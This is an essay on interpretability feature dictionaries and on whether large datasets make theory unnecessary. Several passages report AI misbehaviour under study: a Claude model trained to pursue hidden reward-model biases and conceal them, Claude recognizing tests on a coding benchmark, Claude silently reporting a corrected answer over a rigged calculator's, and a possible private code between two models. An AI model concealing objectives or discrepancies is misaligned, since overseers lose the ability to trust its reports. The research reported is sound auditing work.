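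Some models have a common ancestor. Developers usually make a chat model by training an existing model further, so both start from the same weights. *Gemma Scope 2* used this shared origin to adapt the original models' dictionaries to the chat versions. Labels could carry over too, but further training can change what a feature does, much as a duplicated gene can take on a new function.

Matching features is harder when the models are unrelated. The tenth number in one model's activation has no connection with the tenth number in another's, and the activations may differ in length. One solution is to run the same text through both models and look for features that fire on the same tokens. In *Towards Universality* (2025), Wang, Ge and colleagues compared a transformer, the usual kind of language model, with Mamba, which doesn't use attention, in this way. They found that most features had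 a similar counterpart in the other model.

This is encouraging, but two features can fire on the same tokens and have different effects. Features tied to single tokens can also match when neither network has learned anything, so comparisons between models should include random networks to measure how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

Another solution is to translate one model's activations into the other's. Researchers record both models' activations on the same text and find the grid of weights M and the constant list c that make

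h_B ≈ M h_A + c

as accurate as possible. A feature with direction d in model A then has the direction M d in model B, and its label could move with it. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Alan Chen, Jack Merullo and colleagues moved whole dictionaries between models of different sizes in this way. Starting from a smaller model's dictionary could halve the cost of training one for a larger model. Not all features transferred equally well, and those for meaning behaved differently from those for the structure of text. The translation is also likely to be least reliable for rare features, which have little influence on M.

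Meng and colleagues trained an explainer that can label a second dictionary for the same layer of the same model, because directions have the same meaning in both. But when two dictionaries for that layer are trained with different random seeds, many features in one have no counterpart in the other. A new model's catalogue could therefore probably reuse labels for common features, but rare features would need new ones.

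Biologists learned to treat labels copied from similar genes as hypotheses. Strasser notes that journals at first accepted a database match as enough evidence to publish a gene's function, but soon required an experiment as well. A feature label copied from another model could likewise have an evidence code that marks it as copied until someone tests it on the new model.

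## What researchers have done with feature dictionaries

Researchers have also judged dictionaries by what they can do with them, because a dictionary's usefulness doesn't depend only on how good its labels are. One with many bad labels could still contain the few features someone needs to explain a particular output. So far, dictionaries have worked better for tracing computations and suggesting hypotheses than for detecting concepts that people can name in advance.

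### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to one output on one prompt, with arrows showing how the features affected one another. To draw these graphs, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers and replaced the MLP neurons with those features. The substitute model does not match the original exactly, so they added error terms to make up the difference on each prompt. They also copied the original's attention patterns without trying to explain them. Finally, they removed features with little effect on the output and grouped related ones by hand.

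One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or by having memorized a similar sentence. The graph showed both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and this group then activated features that promote "Austin". The other route was a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

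Because the graph describes the substitute model, the group tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by using Oakland instead of Dallas in the prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the results.

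The labels alone would not have been enough for this. One of the Texas features fires on text about Texas law and government, which has nothing to do with the question, so even an accurate label could give a poor idea of what the feature contributes here.

Another graph showed how the model wrote a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to find the rhyme only at the end of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

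The group estimates, without a formal test, that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in those the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. When the method works, a trained person can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking takes longer.

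### Reading a feature's role from the weights

An attribution graph explains one output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for what features do in general, using only the weights of the model and the autoencoder. They calculated two lists of scores for each feature, with one score per token in the vocabulary. The first uses the VocabProj calculation to find the tokens that the feature promotes. The second is

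in = W_E e,

where e is the feature's row of encoder weights and W_E is the table of numbers that the model uses to represent each token at its first layer. Its highest scores belong to tokens that tend to activate the feature.

Liu and Deng then tested whether each list pointed to a clear group of tokens. For a feature to pass, its top ten tokens had to be similar in spelling and in how the model represents them, and its scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed this output test.

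The other three quarters may still be meaningful. A feature for sarcasm would fail because sarcastic sentences have no particular vocabulary. The percentages also depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set so that half of the features in one layer would meet each requirement.

The pattern across layers depends much less on the cutoffs. In the Gemma models, many features pass in the first layers, fewer in the middle and more again near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none pass the output test in the early layers, but over half do in the last layer. On the input test, many of Llama's features pass in the early layers and almost none pass after the first third of the model. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them, while Llama has separate tables.

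The study also identified features that influence the next layer's attention. Some make a token draw information from only a few places, and others make a token attract attention from later tokens. Removing a feature of the first type changed the attention pattern far more than removing a comparable feature, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161 depending on the test. For the second type, the ratios were 9 to 37. A catalogue entry with only a label and some passages omits these effects. Identifying these features requires no example text, so catalogues could easily add this information.

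### Patterns across many features

In the Gemma models, the number of these attention features rises and falls every two layers, a pattern nobody could discover by reading labels one at a time. It matches the design of Gemma 2, whose layers alternate between attending to nearby text and attending to all of it. Liu and Deng found no such pattern in Llama, which lacks this alternation. This is probably the best-explained regularity found across a dictionary, but it reflects something the model's engineers already knew.

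Lindsey and colleagues found recurring arrangements in their graphs. When Claude answers as an assistant, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for well-known people and things suppress them. Many graphs also contain both a direct and an indirect route to the same feature, as with Dallas and Austin. In gene regulation, biologists call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop. Other features, common in the last layers, fire just before a particular word and make that word less likely. The group suspects that these features regulate the model's confidence but doesn't know why they are so common. The group did not count how often each arrangement occurs.

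*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) looked at the shape of a whole dictionary by treating each feature's direction as a point in space. The points form a cloud that is wider in some directions than in others. If v_k is the variance of the cloud along its k-th widest direction, then approximately

v_k ∝ k^(−α).

With α = 1, for example, the variance along the hundredth direction would be a hundredth of the variance along the first. Randomly placed points would not give this pattern. The researchers call the shape a "fractal cucumber". The steepness of the decline varies from layer to layer, and they left the origin of the pattern for later work. The variance falls more steeply for the features than for the model's activations, so the autoencoder may be responsible for some of the pattern. Repeating the measurement on a random network would help to check this.

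Arranging features by their labels makes a map easier to read but less trustworthy. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2, then arranged the features by how similar their labels were. A user can start with a few broad clusters, such as punctuation, and zoom in on smaller ones. The map helped to find unusual features, including one for dashes and list markers. The paper demonstrates the tool on one dictionary and does not measure whether people find more with it than by searching.

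Part of the map also seems to come from the labelling procedure. The prompt put double angle brackets around each token where a feature fired. Several labels describe the feature as responding to tokens "highlighted" with these brackets, and the paper lists the empty brackets among the placeholder markers it found. The explainer probably treated the prompt's markings as part of the text, and labels with this error then ended up grouped together on the map.

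### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

If features match the concepts a model uses, they should help detect those concepts. Researchers usually detect concepts with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared feature-based probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing the names of basketball players and telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They expected this to help when the training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, or when the test examples were of a different kind, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features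 should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Feature-based probes did not help on average in any of these conditions. In its main comparison, the group simulated someone who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on practice examples and then uses it on new ones. With plenty of balanced data, this person would have chosen a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Average performance was slightly lower than it would have been without feature-based probes among the options, because a method that does best on the practice examples can do worse on new ones.

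A reasonable label can mislead. For example, a feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

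Some apparent successes disappeared when the researchers improved the competing method. Most of their probes used only the last token of a text. When they let the feature-based probes use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, the share of tasks these probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave ordinary probes a suitable way to use the whole text. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that this happened repeatedly, although they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

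Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result with probes trained to detect harmful requests. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on new datasets and new jailbreaks. No single dictionary feature was enough to fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse on the new data. Adapting the dictionary to chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on activations reconstructed from the dictionary than on the originals, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded some of the information about harmful intent.

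In 2025 the team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, partly because of its own result and partly because other groups had reported similar failures at detecting concepts, steering models and removing knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They thought the field had probably invested too much in the technique, but still expected it to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. Even so, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* later that year.

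### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that these tests use the wrong task. In each test, a person names a concept and then tries to detect it or make the model express it, and good direct methods already exist for that. A probe trained on the original activation also has an advantage, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original. The group argues that dictionaries are more useful for finding unknown concepts, as when someone wants to know what makes people click on a headline.

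Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text, which Movva and others published in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its first three steps, and Peng and colleagues add a fourth:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of whole texts.
2. Find the features that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks.
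3. Have a language model compare texts that strongly activate each feature with texts that do not, and describe the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis.
4. Have a language model mark which texts contain the described concept, and check whether the concept itself predicts the outcome.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the method found that headlines mentioning surprise or shock got more engagement, and that mentions of food safety problems were associated with lower restaurant ratings. Neither finding is especially surprising, but researchers did not have to propose them in advance. According to Peng and colleagues, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

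The fourth step is a good answer to many complaints about features. If a feature for surprise misses half of all surprising headlines, a detector based on it will miss them too. But in hypothesis generation the feature only has to suggest the idea, which the fourth step then checks against every headline. A wrong label is also likely to fail that check. The check can't help with concepts that have no feature, because the method never suggests them.

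It doesn't establish causes either. Surprising headlines, for example, may get more clicks because they tend to be about celebrities. To address this, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* lets researchers specify other variables to control for when selecting features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies dictionaries to economics and social science, tests a large set of hypotheses instead of filtering features by how well they predict an outcome. Such tests have to allow for chance, because testing 10,000 features unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% threshold would make about 500 appear to matter.

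Researchers have used the same approach to compare models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes the hypothesis that Grok 4 asks users for more context more often than GPT-5 does, and reports a difference of 45.6 percentage points. Neel Nanda worked on this study and on both of the negative ones. Peng and colleagues also describe a study of the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In that study, raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to mark down responses that emphasized environmental sustainability.

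Simple methods can also make discoveries, which blurs the division between known and unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for full stops could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The feature worked because of a flaw in the dataset, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe run on a large body of text was most active on punctuation, which would have led them to the same flaw. Features still have some advantages, since many already have labels on Neuronpedia and they can separate patterns that a single probe would combine. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors*, published in October 2026, uses features to find signs of AI-written text and reports that these make strong classifiers.

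Hypothesis generation also mostly helps researchers learn about headlines, reviews and other texts, rather than how a network works. Its success is a reason to build dictionaries, but only weak evidence that their features are parts of the model's computation.

### Putting activations into words

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes activations without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation ĥ close to the original h. The group measures success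 as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to a token. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Some early runs without the first stage produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. Since training doesn't reward explanations for being readable or true, the two models could develop a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, changing their order and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

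The group measured how informative the explanations were using five tests in which they knew something the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they do not show that the method is better than simpler ones.

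The explanations also contain false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. The explanations were right more often about general themes than about details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

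A reader can check an explanation's statements about the text against the text itself, but has no similar way to check its statements about what the model is computing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations showed signs of Claude recognizing a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly confirm such figures, but they found that rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower them, as one would expect if the figures measure something real.

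### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's researchers have tried both methods on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they trained to have a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

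Lindsey and colleagues found features for these biases that were active whenever the model answered as an assistant, whatever the subject. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model replied "Chocolate", but it replied "vegetables" when they suppressed the bias features. In the attribution graph, however, other routes that led directly from general recipe features to chocolate contributed more to the original answer. Training had apparently taught the model to suggest chocolate in recipes directly, as well as to pursue the biases.

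It is harder to find such an objective without knowing it exists. In an earlier experiment, AI agents acting as auditors succeeded with an autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents, and failed with one whose training data did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text only. An auditor succeeded if it established that the model's odd habits came from knowing about reward-model biases. Without access to the model's training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Their features pointed to separate biases, such as the chocolate bias, but not to what the biases had in common.

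The general-purpose dictionary clearly failed here, though the comparison was not entirely even. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what the model had learned about the invented study. A real auditor could use the same advantage if the developer provided the weights. The result also comes from one artificial case, and an auditor with natural language autoencoders still failed at least 85% of the time. When the researchers trained the autoencoders on a later layer, the explanations did not mention reward models.

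### Whether catalogues are still needed

A natural language autoencoder can combine words freely, so it does not need a separate entry for every concept or a second step to label the entries. It will often be more convenient than looking up hundreds of features for understanding a single strange response. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

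Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, which writes an explanation of each activation, is much less practical than a sparse autoencoder for large amounts of text. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million. A sparse autoencoder needs only a few matrix multiplications. Its features also keep the same index numbers from one text to the next, so a researcher can count how often a feature fires, use it in a search or connect it to others in a circuit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that their method can't currently show how a model combines information across layers or what algorithm the model uses.

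Researchers can also use each method to check the other. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude used it but reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, as it showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the calculator returned its result.

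Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presents preliminary work on sparse autoencoders that describe a whole turn of a conversation. An ordinary dictionary with 50 active features at each token produces 25,000 feature strengths for a 500-token reply. The new version averages the activations over the turn first, which leaves about 50. In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The most active ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged ones were about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often include specific words from the text.

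## The argument that enough data makes theory unnecessary

Researchers can already use feature dictionaries to trace circuits and generate hypotheses without a general theory of how networks represent things. If larger catalogues keep proving useful, such a theory may be unnecessary. The best-known argument of this kind predates feature dictionaries and applies to all of science. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) argued that very large collections of data were making the scientific method obsolete.

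### Anderson's argument

Chris Anderson was then editor-in-chief of the technology magazine *Wired*. The essay does not set out its argument in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Every scientific model is wrong in some way. Newton's mechanics fails for atoms, and inheritance is more complicated than Mendel's dominant and recessive genes.
2. Scientists have needed models because a correlation might be a coincidence, and knowing the mechanism behind it gives them a reason to trust it.
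3. With petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), algorithms can find trustworthy correlations without a mechanism.
4. Trustworthy correlations are enough for science to advance.

Scientists can therefore stop looking for models and let algorithms look for patterns.

Most of the examples come from Google, whose software ranked web pages by the links to them and translated text statistically, without any account of what the words meant. The main scientific example is Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and discovered thousands of unknown species. Venter knew each species only as a sequence unlike any other in the database, and could not say what it looked like or how it lived. Anderson thought Venter had advanced biology more with this work than anyone else of his generation.

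Venter's list resembles a feature catalogue, since both record many things that researchers have detected but know little about. But the list depends on theory, because an unfamiliar sequence is evidence of a new species only if sequences differ more between species than within them. Biologists knew this before Venter's voyage.

People who say that data will replace theory may mean any of three things:

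- Prediction is all we need, so scientists can do without explanations.
- Laws will emerge from the data once the data are complete enough.
- Machines can do the theorising.

Anderson mainly argued for the first claim. The other two both imply that there will still be theories, but they differ on where those theories will come from. A program that discovered a new law of physics would support the third claim, but it would not show that laws are unnecessary.

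### Coincidence, cause and purpose

The computer scientist Ed Felten accepted that enough data can rule out coincidence, but argued in *The End of Theory? Not Likely* (2008) that a correlation does not show what causes what. If people who eat spinach have stronger muscles, spinach may build muscle, or people in poor health may avoid it, perhaps because it is bad for them. In the second case, telling everyone to eat more spinach would do harm. More records of who eats spinach won't show which explanation is right, but an experiment could.

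Felten may have conceded too much about coincidence, because a larger collection often has more variables, which add coincidences, as well as more observations, which remove them. If an outcome is compared with a million unrelated variables, using 100 observations of each, a few dozen will have a correlation stronger than 0.4 by chance. With 10,000 observations, none will. Similarly, according to a blog reply to Anderson, also headed *The End of Theory* (2008), the patterns found by a statistical model without constraints would be mere coincidences. Sparse autoencoders also depend on a constraint, the limit on active features.

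Other critics objected to the fourth premise. In *The end of theory in science?*, Pigliucci (2009) replied that whether it matters why people do things depends on the purpose. An advertiser may need only the pattern in what people do, but Pigliucci thought a scientist should also want to explain it. The physicist Sean Carroll went further in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), arguing that hypotheses are the whole point of science because theory is how people understand the world.

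*Defining the Scientific method*, a 2009 editorial in the biology journal Nature Methods, asked whether producing parts lists and correlations without functional models is science, and answered with "a qualified no" under the usual definition. That definition may be too narrow. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) examined major discoveries since 1900 and found that 25% did not follow the textbook method in full and 23% involved no experiment. So a parts list could well be good science, and asking what someone can do with it is more useful than asking whether it counts as science.

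### Predicting flu, proteins and hurricanes

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, seemed to be what Anderson had in mind. Its makers compared 50 million common search terms with official US figures for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that fitted best. On data they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, and Google could publish them a week or two earlier.

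Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009. Google revised it, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues reported that official figures from three weeks earlier were a better guide to current flu levels. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

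One reason for the failure was that the makers had 50 million search terms to fit to only 1,152 data points, so some terms matched just because they also peaked in winter. They had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. People's searches also changed, partly because of news about flu and partly because Google altered the search engine.

AlphaFold is a neural network from DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have deposited their measurements since 1971. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest that uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold does not explain how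 a chain of amino acids folds, but a chemist who needs only the shape doesn't need that explanation.

AI has also improved hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model was among the most accurate at predicting where storms would go.

Both successes drew on theory. AlphaFold compares a protein with its relatives in other species because its designers knew that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together in evolution. DeepMind's hurricane model was trained partly on a reconstruction of past weather that meteorologists made by combining observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. But the hurricane model's users don't need to know any of this to decide whether to evacuate a town, so the first claim is right for some purposes.

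In both cases, scientists can measure the target without using the method. Laboratories determine protein shapes with X-rays or electron microscopes, and aircraft and satellites track where a hurricane went. Google Flu Trends also had an independent target, the official figures, which let other people find out that its estimates were wrong. But it lacked a stable relation between input and target. People with flu may search for different things from one year to the next, whereas a protein sequence keeps folding in much the same way.

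### What a feature catalogue should predict

Feature labels are usually judged by how well they predict where the feature fires. Unlike a protein's shape, this target is not independent, because the autoencoder produces the features. Labels for features from random networks also score highly, so a label can predict its feature perfectly and still describe nothing that the network learned.

The network's output is a better target for prediction, since anyone can observe it without a dictionary. But anyone with a copy of the network can predict its output by running it, and in that sense researchers had a perfect predictor before they trained any autoencoders. If they needed only prediction, they would need neither a theory nor a catalogue.

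Every's *Against Explanations*, a more recent defence of the first claim, faces a similar difficulty. It proposes giving up on explanations in fields such as psychology, where good ones have been hard to find, and relying on AI models that predict. The essay adds that people can inspect and debug an AI model, unlike a person's intuition. But to do that well, they would have to understand the model, which is the problem feature catalogues are supposed to help with.

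A copy of the network shows what it does only on the prompts somebody runs. Nobody can run them all, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. A catalogue could be valuable if it helped people predict what the network will do on kinds of prompt they have not tried, or after a change they have not made. To test this, researchers could write down predictions using the catalogue, have other people make predictions from ordinary transcripts alone, and then run the network to see who was right.

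Lindsey and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they replaced Texas features with California features and the model output "Sacramento". In the audits of the model with a hidden objective, auditors looked for a fact about its training that researchers knew because they had put it there. General-purpose sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the auditors find it. Neither test covers a whole catalogue, and no counterpart to CASP tests different groups' catalogues against each other on the same unseen cases.

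### Whether laws emerge from complete data

Carroll's reply to Anderson contains a good example for the second claim. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found three laws of planetary motion in the observations that Tycho Brahe had collected. If T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance, in units of the Earth's distance, the third law is

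T² = a³.

Mars's orbit has a semi-major axis of 1.524 astronomical units, so by Kepler's third law its period is 1.88 years. Kepler did not simply read the answer off the data, although the law looks as if it emerged from a large catalogue. He tried other curves before settling on ellipses.

Later in the century, Isaac Newton derived Kepler's laws from a theory of motion and gravity. For a light planet orbiting a star of mass M, the theory gives

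T² = 4π²a³ / (GM),

where G is a constant. Around a star with four times the Sun's mass, a planet at Mars's distance would take half as long, or 0.94 years. Kepler's law does not give this answer. Better records of the Sun's planets would not have helped, because they all orbit the same star and M never varied. A complete record of what happens can leave out what would happen if something were different.

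Researchers who study neural networks are better placed than Kepler because they can deliberately change what they study. But they can't make every possible change, so they have to decide which ones to make.

Collections also tend to be less complete than they seem. *Big Data*, a popular 2013 book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, suggested that datasets could grow to include everything about a phenomenon, so researchers would no longer have to worry about sampling. In *What Difference Does Quantity Make?* (2014), the philosopher Sabina Leonelli compared this idea with what happened in biology, using databases for three of the most closely studied organisms, a fruit fly, a nematode worm and a small plant. These were among the best collections in biology, but they held only a small part of the data that biologists produced.

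Genome sequences were easy to include because laboratories produce them with standard machines. Data on development and behaviour come in many formats and were mostly left out, so the missing data were not a random selection. Physicists have to be even more selective. Carroll cites an estimate that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce 10 petabytes of data a second and store about 15 a year, the output of a second and a half. Physicists have to decide in advance which collisions to keep.

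Leonelli mainly argues that nobody infers anything directly from data. Before biologists can reuse a dataset, a curator has to convert it to a common format, record which strain and instruments it came from, and choose keywords so that others can find it. Those keywords partly determine how people later use the data, and many biologists distrust the databases because they distrust the categories. Even evidence codes rest on debatable assumptions, such as the idea that measurements on living organisms are always more trustworthy than simulations. Similar codes for features would probably cause similar disputes, for example over whether a test on new text should count for more than a change in the output.

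Feature dictionaries avoid much of this labour, since one piece of software produces all the activations in the same format. But they have a theory built in. A sparse autoencoder represents concepts as directions and assumes that only a few are present at a time, so it describes every network in those terms, even if they don't suit the network. Hallam Stevens made the same point about biology at a 2013 conference on the history of big data. According to Hounshell and Midena's report, *"Historicizing Big Data" Conference* (2014), Stevens thought computers had changed biology but rejected the idea of science without theory, because the theories are in the hardware, software and databases.

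Large collections are not new in biology, as Leonelli emphasizes and as Strasser does in his history of sequence databases. Naturalists have had more specimens than they could handle since the early modern period. Staffan Müller-Wille described how eighteenth- and nineteenth-century naturalists began to number species, after which increasing the number became an end in itself. The best botanists were those with access to the most species. The advertised size of feature dictionaries has grown steadily, which encourages the same mistake of pursuing size for its own sake, when a larger dictionary is not always better.

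Laws could still emerge from feature catalogues, but the few regularities researchers have found so far are either unexplained or reflect designs that engineers already knew about.

### Whether machines can do the theorising

By 2026 AI agents could carry out whole research projects, so this claim is no longer speculative. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five agents. Each team tried to reduce one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks, in a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

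The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would get 0.5. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them got zero.

The agents' methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents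 from a human idea did not improve their results.

This research is impressive, but it isn't quite theorising. The agents had to raise a score, which they could do without knowing why a method worked. They also relied on earlier work. For flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one approach from the literature, and results were worse in a run without a literature review. Chen and colleagues point out that agents would have no target if a failure had no benchmark.

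Choosing what to study is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They used 92 pairs in which experienced researchers strongly preferred one proposal after discussion. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

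These results are weaker evidence about judgement than they might seem. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right. The researchers also often disagreed with each other, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before discussion. Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal addressed it.

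*IdeaTaste* (2026) used a more objective standard. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the ones with no human counterpart lowest, which suggests that these were not good ideas people had missed.

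AI agents therefore do well when someone has defined the problem and success can be measured. The evidence that they can choose good problems is much weaker, although it comes from a handful of tests and the models are improving quickly. If they learn to produce good theories, science will still have theories, so their success would be a poor argument for Anderson's conclusion that theory is unnecessary.

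### The best case for network catalogues

Neural networks suit a data-first approach better than almost anything else scientists study. Researchers can record every activation exactly, whereas biologists measure a few molecules in a cell and disturb the cell by doing so. Researchers can also repeat an experiment and get the same result, or change one feature while holding everything else fixed. Labelling is cheap enough to cover every feature in a dictionary. Leonelli's curators had none of these advantages, so an optimist could reasonably argue that lessons from biology do not apply to neural networks.

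These advantages do little to support the first claim, because the network already predicts its own output. They nearly provide the complete data that the second claim requires, at least for the texts that researchers choose to run through the network. But the catalogue is a selective summary of those data, and even complete records would not show which patterns are laws.

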